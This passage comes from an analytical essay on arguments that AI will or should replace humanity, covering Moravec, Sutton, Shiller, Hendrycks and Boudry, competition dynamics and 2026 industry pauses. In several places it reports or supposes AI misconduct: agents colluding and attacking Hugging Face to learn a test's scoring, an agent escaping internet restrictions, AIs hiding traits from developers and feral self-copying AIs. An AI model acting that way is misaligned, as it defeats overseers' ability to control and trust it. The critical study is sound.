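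## The argument from evolution: AI as humanity's heir

Verdon and bayeslord treat evolution as one case of a law about energy. An older argument for replacement starts from evolution and describes AI as humanity's child. Most parents expect their children to outlive them and hope the children will do better than they did. Someone who sees intelligent machines this way may find human extinction no more horrifying than growing old.

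### Moravec's mind children

Moravec, who made this comparison famous, points out that people inherit information both through genes and through culture, which includes everything they pass on by speech, books and computers. In *Mind Children*, Moravec argues that culture has evolved faster and faster since the invention of printing. It still needs human bodies to carry it on, but machines do more of this work every year. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves without help, culture will pass directly from one generation of them to the next, and human DNA "will find itself out of a job". Genes would then be replaced, as the clay crystals were in Cairns-Smith's story.

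On this account, a machine is our descendant because of what it has learned from us, much as a pupil can be a teacher's heir without sharing the teacher's DNA. Moravec once said he had "no loyalty to DNA", and Leithauser's *New Yorker* review *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989) took its title from that remark.

Moravec regrets that so much of what people learn dies with them, and he hopes to save it by moving minds into computers. He imagines a robot surgeon that writes a program to simulate one thin layer of a patient's brain. The patient, who is awake, presses a button to switch between the real layer and the simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end the skull is empty and, Moravec believes, the mind is in the machine. He therefore expects that people will be able to join their successors. Some people in the industry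 still hope for this. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) reports a guest's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to reproduce biologically. Leithauser was less sure that anyone would survive the change, because he thought death shapes human life so deeply that people who became immortal might no longer be human.

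In *Superhumanism*, an interview by the journalist Charles Platt, Moravec also described a plan for people who stayed as they were. By about 2040, he predicted, robots would do every job better than people, and governments would tax robot-run companies to give everyone a pension from birth. (His timetable has already slipped, since he expected robots that could repair cars and clean bathrooms around 2010.) Programmers would build laws into the companies, and law-abiding companies would suppress any that went wrong. When Platt objected that this seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said that designing the machines and their laws would be "the most important thing humanity ever does".

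Moravec did not expect the laws to hold everywhere. A company might go bankrupt and leave its research machines unsupervised in space, where they would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and compete for materials and sunlight. These machines hardly fit the comparison with children, because nobody would have brought them up. Competition would favour any trait that helped them seize ore and energy, whether or not it was related to human culture. After enough generations, they might have lost all the traits that led Moravec to call them our heirs.

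The economist Robin Hanson uses the idea of mind children to argue against the view that evolution gives people a reason to side with humans over AIs. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he compares AIs to future people who settle in space. The settlers and the people then on Earth might each favour their own side. But people alive now could be ancestors of both groups, so evolution gives them no general reason to be hostile to either. Hanson argues that AIs are likewise our descendants, who will spread through the space of possible minds as the settlers spread through physical space.

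But settlers, unlike AIs, would carry their ancestors' genes, so anyone who measures descent by genes should think of AIs as competitors rather than relatives. Hanson therefore has to measure descent by culture, as Moravec does. Neither measure settles what people should care about. Parents love adopted children who share none of their genes, and passing on human culture to AIs does not oblige people to give up their place to them.

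### Sutton's argument for succession

Sutton is best known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. He set out his case for succession in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel's *Richard Sutton*. It has four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
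2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

If the first premise is true, humanity cannot simply agree to stop. If the next two are true, someone will build superintelligence, and if the last is true, it will end up in charge. Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, though he adds that the successors may not be AIs but "augmented humans", people made more intelligent by technology. His premises are open to dispute, but Patel accepted all four, so they could discuss how people should feel about the conclusion.

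None of the premises is about whether the successor would be good. Sutton told Patel that there could be bad outcomes as well as good ones. But three months earlier in Singapore, he had said that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

Sutton's case for welcoming succession is separate from his case that it will happen. He says people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so discovering how intelligence works would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He then asks his listeners to take the universe's point of view. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, as when a couple has an intelligent child without any theory of intelligence. Someone who designs an intelligent machine does understand it, he says, and so can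 change it in new ways and at a different speed. The machine can then design others. He counts design as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life.

Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see these machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or to see them as not us and be horrified. He recommends pride. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says people should embrace it with courage and a sense of adventure.

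A stage of the universe is not better just because it comes later. The stars will eventually burn out, and few people would call the dark universe that follows an improvement. Sutton needs another reason to admire designed minds, and the one he gives is that their makers will understand them. That reason does not apply to today's neural networks, because the engineers who train them cannot fully explain what they have learned. By Sutton's definition, these networks are therefore closer to replicators than to designs.

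Sutton does not claim that researchers have reached this understanding yet. At a conference in July 2026, he gave people a 10 per cent chance of understanding intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040, as Jin (2026) reported in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*. He had earlier given something like human-level general AI a 25 per cent chance by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. The two forecasts are about slightly different things, but he does not seem to have become more confident about the near future.

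Also in July 2026, Sutton left the company Keen to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, as a human brain does (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He considers large language models about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. If another company builds superintelligence first, by methods nobody understands, the AI may displace people without being the achievement Sutton wants them to be proud of.

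Sutton's research also weakens the family tie that Moravec described. Language models learn from human writing, so they inherit human culture fairly literally. Sutton expects machines that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, because he thinks methods that rely on human knowledge have always eventually lost to methods that don't. People would have designed such a machine, but it might have learned little from them.

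### Patel's objection

Patel answered that kinship would not make a successor acceptable. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would worry about handing power to them. Even people who count AIs as family need to know how those AIs would behave.

Sutton replied that most people have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments anyway. *Richard Sutton*, an episode of Daniel Faggella's podcast, makes a similar claim in its subtitle, "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Sutton added that people who are satisfied with the world tend to be suspicious of change, whereas he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel said that a Russian in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was ruling badly and still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it.

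Patel's argument is stronger. People who have no say over nuclear weapons still have good reason to care who does. If the world is in a bad state, that is a reason to look for a change that would improve it, not to accept any change that comes.

Sutton is more persuasive when he argues for humility. He thinks people should try to make the future good, but should not feel entitled to it because they were here first. He calls it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because other people want something different and this leads to conflict. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with their children, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said that parents can still teach a child to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton's humility should also apply to AI developers. If they build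 a superintelligence that takes control, they impose one future on everybody, which is at least as aggressive as asking them to wait.

Sutton also said that change should be voluntary, and called this very important. This is hard to reconcile with his premises. If nobody can speak for humanity, nobody can consent on its behalf. He may mean that each person should be free to accept or refuse augmentation. But a right to refuse is worth little to people who can't defend it, and by his fourth premise those who refuse will lose power to those who accept.

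Sutton hopes that cooperation will protect humans. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in Toronto in which Sutton said that people should treat some AIs more like citizens than tools, though not systems such as self-driving cars. He thought it would be unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves, and warned that they might eventually assert themselves as our "successors". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. But sailors, hunters and the animals they brought with them killed off the dodo and the great auk without anyone intending to exterminate them, and many people who worry about superintelligence fear the same kind of carelessness.

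In Singapore, Sutton proposed changing the world AIs live in, instead of the AIs themselves, so that they would see cooperation as natural. Good laws do make people behave better. But a selfish being has reason to cooperate only while others can offer it something or punish it, and a superintelligence might need nothing from us. Also, before a reinforcement learning program can learn from its surroundings, someone has to decide what it gets rewarded for. An AI's makers would have to build in something like the capacity for affection and shame that children usually start out with.

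### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella accepts that a successor has to deserve its place. He says the purpose of artificial general intelligence is to create a worthy successor. In his interview *Joscha Bach*, he describes his series as a search for the kinds of posthuman intelligence that "deserve to steer the future". He describes such a successor as "an entity with more capability, intelligence" and other strengths, according to the notes to a podcast on Podbean.

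Capability and intelligence can't be enough to make an AI worthy, because they would also help it win a struggle for power. Faggella puts most weight on two other traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. Biologists use the second term for the way a living thing produces and maintains itself, and Faggella extends it to an ability to keep growing and developing new powers. A system that ran the world flawlessly but felt nothing would fail his test, and so would one that spent eternity repeating a single pleasant moment. But both traits could come in degrees, and his test sets no threshold for how much of each would justify giving up the future.

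### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives a more careful argument based on the successor's value. Shiller begins by assuming that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose. Such minds could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. He admits that he can't properly defend the claim that they could be conscious. His main reason for thinking so is that neurons control what we do, and engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do.

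Shiller next assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects. Our bodies age and fall ill, and we are often cruel, biased and driven by desires that we can't satisfy. He attributes these defects to evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive rather than traits that made their lives go well. A designer could instead aim directly at good lives.

His third premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is the moral claim that we should make future generations much better off whenever we would have to give up comparatively little to do so, even if this changes who will exist. The last clause deals with a puzzle about climate change. If we burn less coal, people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children, so the people who would have suffered from a hotter climate will never exist. As long as their lives would have been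 worth living, they could not complain that burning the coal made them worse off. Yet most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small benefit to ourselves. So we must have reasons to care how well future lives go, whoever lives them.

That example shows only that we should avoid making the future worse. Shiller argues that we have similar reasons to make it better. When our choices determine who will exist, we can't make particular people better or worse off. We can only choose between a group with better lives and a group with worse ones, and he sees no good way to forbid choosing the worse-off group without also recommending the better-off one. He also points out that most large policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future. If we had strong reasons to avoid the bad effects and none to seek the good ones, we could hardly justify any such policy.

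Shiller also thinks that limited land, energy and materials could support artificial lives more efficiently than human ones. Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion humans with a well-being of 50 each or 20 billion artificial people with a well-being of 90 each. The artificial population would have more well-being both on average and in total (1,800 billion versus 500 billion), so Shiller does not have to decide which measure matters. He concludes that once we can design creatures that have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

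In his proposal, people would have fewer children, or none, until humanity died out, and the last humans would have their artificial children for company. He rules out using force or asking anyone to kill themselves. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but doesn't say that it is a strict duty or that anyone should stop people from having children. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life, because wild animals suffer so much.

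Shiller answers three objections. The first is that our imperfections give life depth. He replies that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right ones, and that designers could give artificial people whichever flaws were good for them. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He expects it to be easier to start again than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and human bodies would still need food and space. The third appeals to the value of diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, and that a few small human communities could survive for diversity's sake.

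His condition about what humans would lose deserves more doubt than he gives it. Many people would count the end of their families, languages and traditions as an enormous loss, even if nobody forced it on them. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue in the universe after we die. This might ease the loss somewhat, since the last humans might feel that someone would carry on what they had started. But Danaher's argument gives us a reason to create artificial offspring, not to get rid of human ones.

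Shiller accepts that some readers will take his conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is wrong. They could deny that we owe much to future generations, which he considers an extreme view. They could say that humans have irreplaceable value, though he suspects this is a bias like favouring one's own race or sex, a comparison that critics dispute. Or they could deny that anyone will be able to create artificial minds, or know that they have, a position he calls "very reasonable".

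### The burden on developers

Sutton's fourth premise would apply to any superintelligence that was clever enough, including a ruthless one with no feelings. Gaining power would not make such an AI a worthy successor by Faggella's standard or meet the conditions in Shiller's argument, and an AI with a wonderful life might never gain power.

Shiller's account of evolution also gives a reason to distrust whichever machines win a competition for survival. If such competition gave humans pain, aggression and endless craving, it could do the same to machines. The defects that Shiller wants designers to leave out might return if companies keep copying whichever system earns the most, or if Moravec's abandoned robots fight over asteroids. Someone who accepts Shiller's argument should therefore want to protect a good successor from the unrestrained competition that accelerationists recommend.

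Developers would also need evidence that the successor was conscious. Moravec thought that a robot could act conscious and say it was, and that nobody could then prove otherwise. That might be a reason to treat the robot kindly, but not enough to justify human extinction. A language model may describe feelings only because it learned from people who have them. Moravec introduces "pleasure" and "pain", in quotation marks, as names for signals that make a robot continue or stop, which an engineer can program into a toy. Leithauser noticed that Moravec then drops the marks and writes as if the robot felt something.

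Even if a developer found good evidence that a machine was conscious, the machine might be miserable, and filling the world with copies of it would be worse than leaving the world empty. The machine may also change after the tests. Sutton himself warned Patel that an AI which sent out copies to learn, then absorbed what they had learned, could take in viruses or hidden goals that "warp you and change you". The developer would therefore have to show that later versions of the machine would be worth having too.

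All of this would have to happen while people could still say no. Shiller's ban on force means that a laboratory may not release a system that takes over without people's agreement, however good the system is. Some laboratories would skip the tests, so somebody would need the power to stop them. Sutton urges people to resist centralised control of AI because the authorities might abuse it. He may be right about the danger, but if each laboratory judged its own machine, the first laboratory to finish would choose humanity's heir.

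## Whether replacement by AI is inevitable

Sutton's case for succession combines four predictions, and he can call succession inevitable only if all four are almost certain. If each had a 90 per cent chance of coming true and they were independent, the chance of all four coming true would be about 66 per cent (0.9^4). The predictions are probably connected, which could make succession more likely than that without making it inevitable.

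Sutton also gives no deadline. He told Patel that researchers will understand intelligence "eventually" and that power will shift "over time". This forecast is hard to disprove because it could still come true even if humans stayed in charge for another five hundred years.

### Whether AI will surpass people

Recent measurements make it risky to assume that AI's abilities will stay limited. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this length at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2026, it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

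Progress on unfamiliar problems has been even faster. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that humans can solve completely. The best AI model at the time scored less than 1 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features OpenAI had designed. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

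The sceptics' best argument concerns abilities that such tests leave out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that a system can be very good at tasks with a clear score and still poor at judging what is worth finding out.

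Sutton himself thinks that language models are a dead end. He told Patel that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He said that a model does not change when something unexpected happens, whereas a squirrel learns from surprises all its life. He also said that language models have no real goal, so in ordinary use they get no feedback on whether they said the right thing. Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, apparently by pursuing the goal of solving the problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a matter of calculation, whereas people and machines have to learn about the physical world from experience.

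If Sutton is right, companies could spend enormous sums on language models and still fall short of superintelligence. But he expects a different method to succeed. Other sceptics expect a longer wait. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level general AI existed, and guessed 2050 as the date if it did. That leaves a one in five chance that it would not happen this century, though the institute suspects that these experts underestimate progress.

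In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) point out that forecasts cannot establish that a trajectory is inevitable, because progress also depends on politics and regulation. Human brains show that matter can produce intelligence, and there is no obvious reason why ours is the best possible kind. Sutton is therefore probably right that researchers will reach superintelligence if they keep trying for long enough. Whether they do keep trying depends on whether anyone can persuade or force them to stop.

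### Hendrycks on natural selection

Intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, and the cleverest people in a country rarely run it. Sutton needs a reason why superintelligent machines would be different. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, offers one in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ from one another, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever works best.

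Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish machines. He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again. This spreads the killers' genes without the lions needing to understand genetics.

The equivalent for AI could begin when one company instructs its AI never to break the law and a rival instructs its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has all the first AI's options plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes make more money. If it then runs the company's advertising for a year without a mistake, managers may stop checking its work, give it vaguer goals and let it control bank accounts and hire staff. Firms that insist on human approval for every decision will fall behind. An AI that has become part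 of everything a company does will also outlast one that a manager can easily switch off.

Hendrycks thinks war could put even more pressure on people to give up control. He imagines leaders who are certain to lose unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, but who think there is a 10 per cent chance they would then lose control of the weapons. They might reasonably take that risk to save their country, even though losing control could kill everyone.

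Some people hope that AIs would keep humans involved because varied groups often make better decisions than uniform ones. Hendrycks expects this to last only until AIs are better than people at all kinds of thinking. After that, he says, adding humans would no more improve the AIs' decisions than adding toddlers would improve a jury's.

Hendrycks therefore agrees with Sutton about where competition leads, but he opposes that outcome and thinks people can "escape and thwart Darwinian logic". He recommends AI safety research, as well as cooperation among companies and nations to remove the pressure to compete. He also wants people to avoid, for several decades, giving AIs rights or building AIs that can suffer. This advice makes sense because his forecast depends on conditions that people can affect. Selection is strong when many different AIs compete intensely and change quickly.

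### How long displacement would take

The strength of selection makes a large difference. Suppose that AI-run firms have 1 per cent of a market and grow by 10 per cent a year, while human-run firms grow by 5 per cent. The AI-run firms start at one ninety-ninth of the size of the others, and the ratio rises each year by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.048. They reach half the market after *t* years, where

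(1.10 ÷ 1.05)^*t* = 99

*t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 99 years.

If the AI-run firms instead gained 50 per cent on their rivals every year, the factor would be 1.5 and they would reach half the market in about 11 years. They would reach 90 per cent between five and six years after that.

Displacement can seem inevitable because firms with any lasting advantage win in the end, but the first calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same for a century. If a government made AI-run firms pay for human supervision, and this cut their growth from 10 per cent to 6, they would need about 485 years. At 5 per cent, they would never gain on other firms. However, AI-run firms in other countries might keep their advantage and take customers from everyone else, so the rule would work much better if many countries adopted it.

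Humans could also lose market share without losing power. In the first example, the human-run firms grow by 5 per cent a year, so they would be about 125 times their original size when the AI-run firms caught up. People might also own the AI-run firms. Humans would be in trouble if the two kinds of firm needed the same limited supply of land or electricity, or if the owners lost control of what they owned.

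### Whether breeders can keep control

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes them selfish. They point out that dogs meet the same conditions, yet most dogs are friendly because breeders kill aggressive ones or stop them from mating. In their view, natural selection tends to produce selfishness when no intelligent being chooses who reproduces. They call an AI domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it copies itself without their supervision. Today's AIs are domesticated by this standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models without human control.

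Hendrycks could answer that competition forces companies to breed dangerous AIs. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, replies that airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety. He thinks nuclear power became safer mainly because the public feared radiation. Hendrycks also cites aviation, but he credits the American regulator that has to approve new aircraft, and notes that deaths on US commercial flights fell by 95 per cent in 20 years. Both explanations may be right, but regulation is probably more important for AI than for aviation, because passengers can see that a plane has crashed, whereas customers may not be able to tell that an AI is deceiving them.

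An AI might also understand how its developers choose among models and hide any trait they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness began. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but an AI might still become selfish because surviving is useful for almost any goal, which is the argument from instrumental drives. Boudry rejects this argument too, saying in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that it "rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled".

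The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with dogs and cattle too reassuring. They argue that breeding cows for milk does not threaten farmers' control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, the advantage humans rely on to stay in control. Many developers also publish their models, so anyone, including criminals, can copy and change them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. He adds that breeders with different tastes have produced many kinds of dog, and that people selecting AI for different traits are similarly unlikely to produce a single selfish kind.

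A chess program can only move pieces on a board, so it is a poor guide to AI agents that can use the internet. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the attack's main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked. The agents were not reproducing or fighting for survival, so the attack does not confirm Hendrycks's theory. They were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, because OpenAI decided which of its models to copy, but the two philosophers had warned that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe.

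Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral one day, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. People who tried to delete it would remove the copies that were easiest to find and leave those best at hiding, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping the defenders. He is also reassured that predators and parasites rarely wipe out their prey or hosts. He admits in a footnote that early humans were an exception, because they were so much more intelligent than other animals that they drove several large species to extinction. This is the case that most resembles superintelligence. Boudry replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas humans would have domesticated AIs on their side, but that defense works only if the AIs stay loyal and are about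 as capable as the enemy.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious or irreversible danger is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators need a way to measure when an AI has become able to evolve. These writers disagree about how close the danger is, but they all want people to control how AIs reproduce, which would be pointless if displacement were inevitable.

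### The competitive trap

Sutton's remaining premise is that nobody can decide for humanity as a whole. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, goes further in its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025), claiming that the course of civilisation "has already been fixed" by physical limits and economic pressures. The essay compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" rather than to the captain of a ship.

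Simultaneous inventions give this view some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones even if Bell had never lived. But people still choose what to do with an invention. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of refrigerators, which could have run on gas. Most use electric motors because the power industry influenced what people bought, not because electric motors were inevitable. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, accepts that people already use AI widely but says its fate depends on the uses that humans design. Mechanize's comparison to a stream also leaves out human choice, since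 people dam and divert streams.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a better reason for pessimism in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He uses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children, as a name for competition in which everyone sacrifices something valuable to keep up and nobody gets ahead. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, which wipes out all their earnings. A filter costs $300 a month, so if all the farmers install one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every other farmer has the same reason to switch his off, and if they all do, they earn nothing again.

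Alexander thinks that much of life works like this, including the race to build AI. Land advises going along with such competition, but Alexander refuses because he thinks it would eventually destroy art, love, philosophy and everything else people value. He hopes for a superintelligence with human values, powerful enough to end the competition, although he knows how dangerous it is to put anyone in complete control. His solution would still leave an AI in charge, so he is trying to save human values more than human rule.

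The fish farmers could solve their problem more simply, with fines. If an inspector charged anyone without a filter $400 a month, a farmer who switched his off would earn $599 instead of $700, so he would leave it on. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that outcomes look much better if they are only 95 per cent selfish. A little goodwill might be enough at the lake, where a few farmers without filters would cost everyone else only a few dollars, but not for superintelligence if a single reckless laboratory could endanger everybody.

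### When people have held back

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list several reasons companies keep working towards human-level AI, including profit and the fear that a less scrupulous rival will get there first. Another is "Gabor's Law", the idea that people end up doing whatever technology makes possible. Human cloning is a counterexample so far. Scientists in Scotland announced a cloned sheep in 1997, and scientists in China announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but many countries have banned human cloning, and nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

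Most countries have also agreed to give up biological weapons by joining a 1972 treaty that bans them. Hendrycks cites treaties like this as proof that nations can agree to limit risks despite their differences. He adds that enforcing the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons stopped several countries from building them.

These examples have limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which was easier because the treaty provided for no regular inspections. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, although most scientists considered this unacceptable. A court sent him to prison, but only after the births. Countries also give up little when they ban cloning, and a biological weapon can infect the army that uses it. AI makes money and gives military advantages at every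 stage, so countries would give up much more by banning it.

Training the most capable AI models would be harder to hide from inspectors than a laboratory growing bacteria, because developers use enormous data centres full of specialised chips. This could change if Sutton's company builds an AI that learns on 20 watts, because inspectors could no longer look for buildings that use a lot of electricity. The historical record therefore gives some reason to think people could delay superintelligence for decades, but much less reason to think they could prevent it for ever.

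### Pauses and promises in 2026

For several years AI companies behaved much like the fish farmers. More than 33,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium, but the companies carried on. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

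But the companies did pause some of their work that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its riskier training for several weeks. In September one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them with tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

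These pauses show that companies in a race can stop, even when it costs them money. They are weaker evidence that the companies can remain paused. Each company made its own decision to pause, in most cases after its own systems had alarmed it, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting its largest training run.

Amodei sought an agreement based on this caution. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to independent evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need many more participants. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

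On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, the United States and China had announced that they would hold talks on AI and set up a channel for dealing with incidents. So rivals can at least negotiate, which counts against the strongest version of Sutton's premise. But most of their commitments carry no penalty for breaking them. The matter was still open in November, when Wang was calling for a change of course and Ansari for a ban.

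### How belief in inevitability can fulfil itself

The belief that nobody can stop the race to build superintelligence can help cause that race, because the people who decide whether to race may act on it. Suppose that two laboratories would both prefer that nobody built superintelligence yet. Each values the outcome in which both hold back at 10, racing at 6 (whatever the other does), and holding back while the other races at 0. A laboratory that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 6 from racing, so it will race unless *p* is above 60 per cent. If both laboratories have heard that nobody can stop AI, and so put *p* at 50 per cent, both will race and the forecast will come true, whereas both would hold back if they put *p* at 70 per cent.

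The more laboratories there are, the harder it is for each to trust that all the others will hold back. If five rivals are each independently 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, which is too low to rely on. An agreement with inspections could raise that chance.

The fish farmers differ because each of them gains by switching off his filter whatever the others do, so they would be helped by a fine but not by more trust. Some AI developers may be like the farmers, especially if they want to dominate the industry and would race even if they were sure everyone else had stopped. Others say they race only because their rivals do. If they mean it, persuading them that the race is unstoppable gives them more reason to continue and makes the race harder to stop.

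The belief also affects people outside the laboratories. According to a passage on workplace technology that Rundle quotes on his website, technological determinism "fosters passivity, quiescence, and resignation". Voters who think the outcome is certain have little reason to demand a law. MIT Technology Review suggests that many people find such forecasts comforting, because they can stop worrying about what the future should be and look for an agreeable place in it. In *The inevitability fetish*, the blogger jodi7768 calls the claim of inevitability the "fundamental ideological core" of AI.

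A frightening forecast can lead people to prevent what it predicts. Hendrycks warns that AIs will displace humans by default because he wants companies and governments to prevent it, and if they listen to him, his prediction will fail. The effect of a forecast depends on whether the forecaster tells people that their actions can change the outcome.

### What people would owe each other if the forecast were right

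Even if AI will certainly replace humanity one day, people still have to decide how to act before then. An engineer who knows that a bridge will eventually fall down must still repair it, warn drivers and close it when it becomes dangerous. Knowing that it will fall doesn't entitle him to blow it up. Similarly, an AI developer who expects AI to replace humanity would still have a duty to test its systems, tell the public what it finds and avoid recklessly hastening the replacement. If replacement came in 200 years instead of 20, billions of people could live out their lives first.

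People might also be able to influence what replaces them and how. Governments could make sure people who lose their jobs to machines have enough to live on, and could protect anyone who does not want to merge with a machine. If Sutton thought nobody could affect any of this, he would have no reason to say that we should try to make the future good.

Hendrycks argues that even people who welcome succession and care mainly about spreading intelligence through the universe should be patient. He says each year of delay would lose them a few galaxies at most. He considers this negligible compared with the risk that, by hurrying, people will create a bad successor or destroy themselves before creating one.

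## The charge of social Darwinism

Hendrycks uses natural selection to warn that competition between AIs could harm people, while Land uses it to argue that ruthless competition produced everything worth having. Critics call Land's kind of reasoning social Darwinism. People have accused one another of social Darwinism since the nineteenth century, and Land is one of the few who accept the label.

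### Spencer, Sumner and Galton

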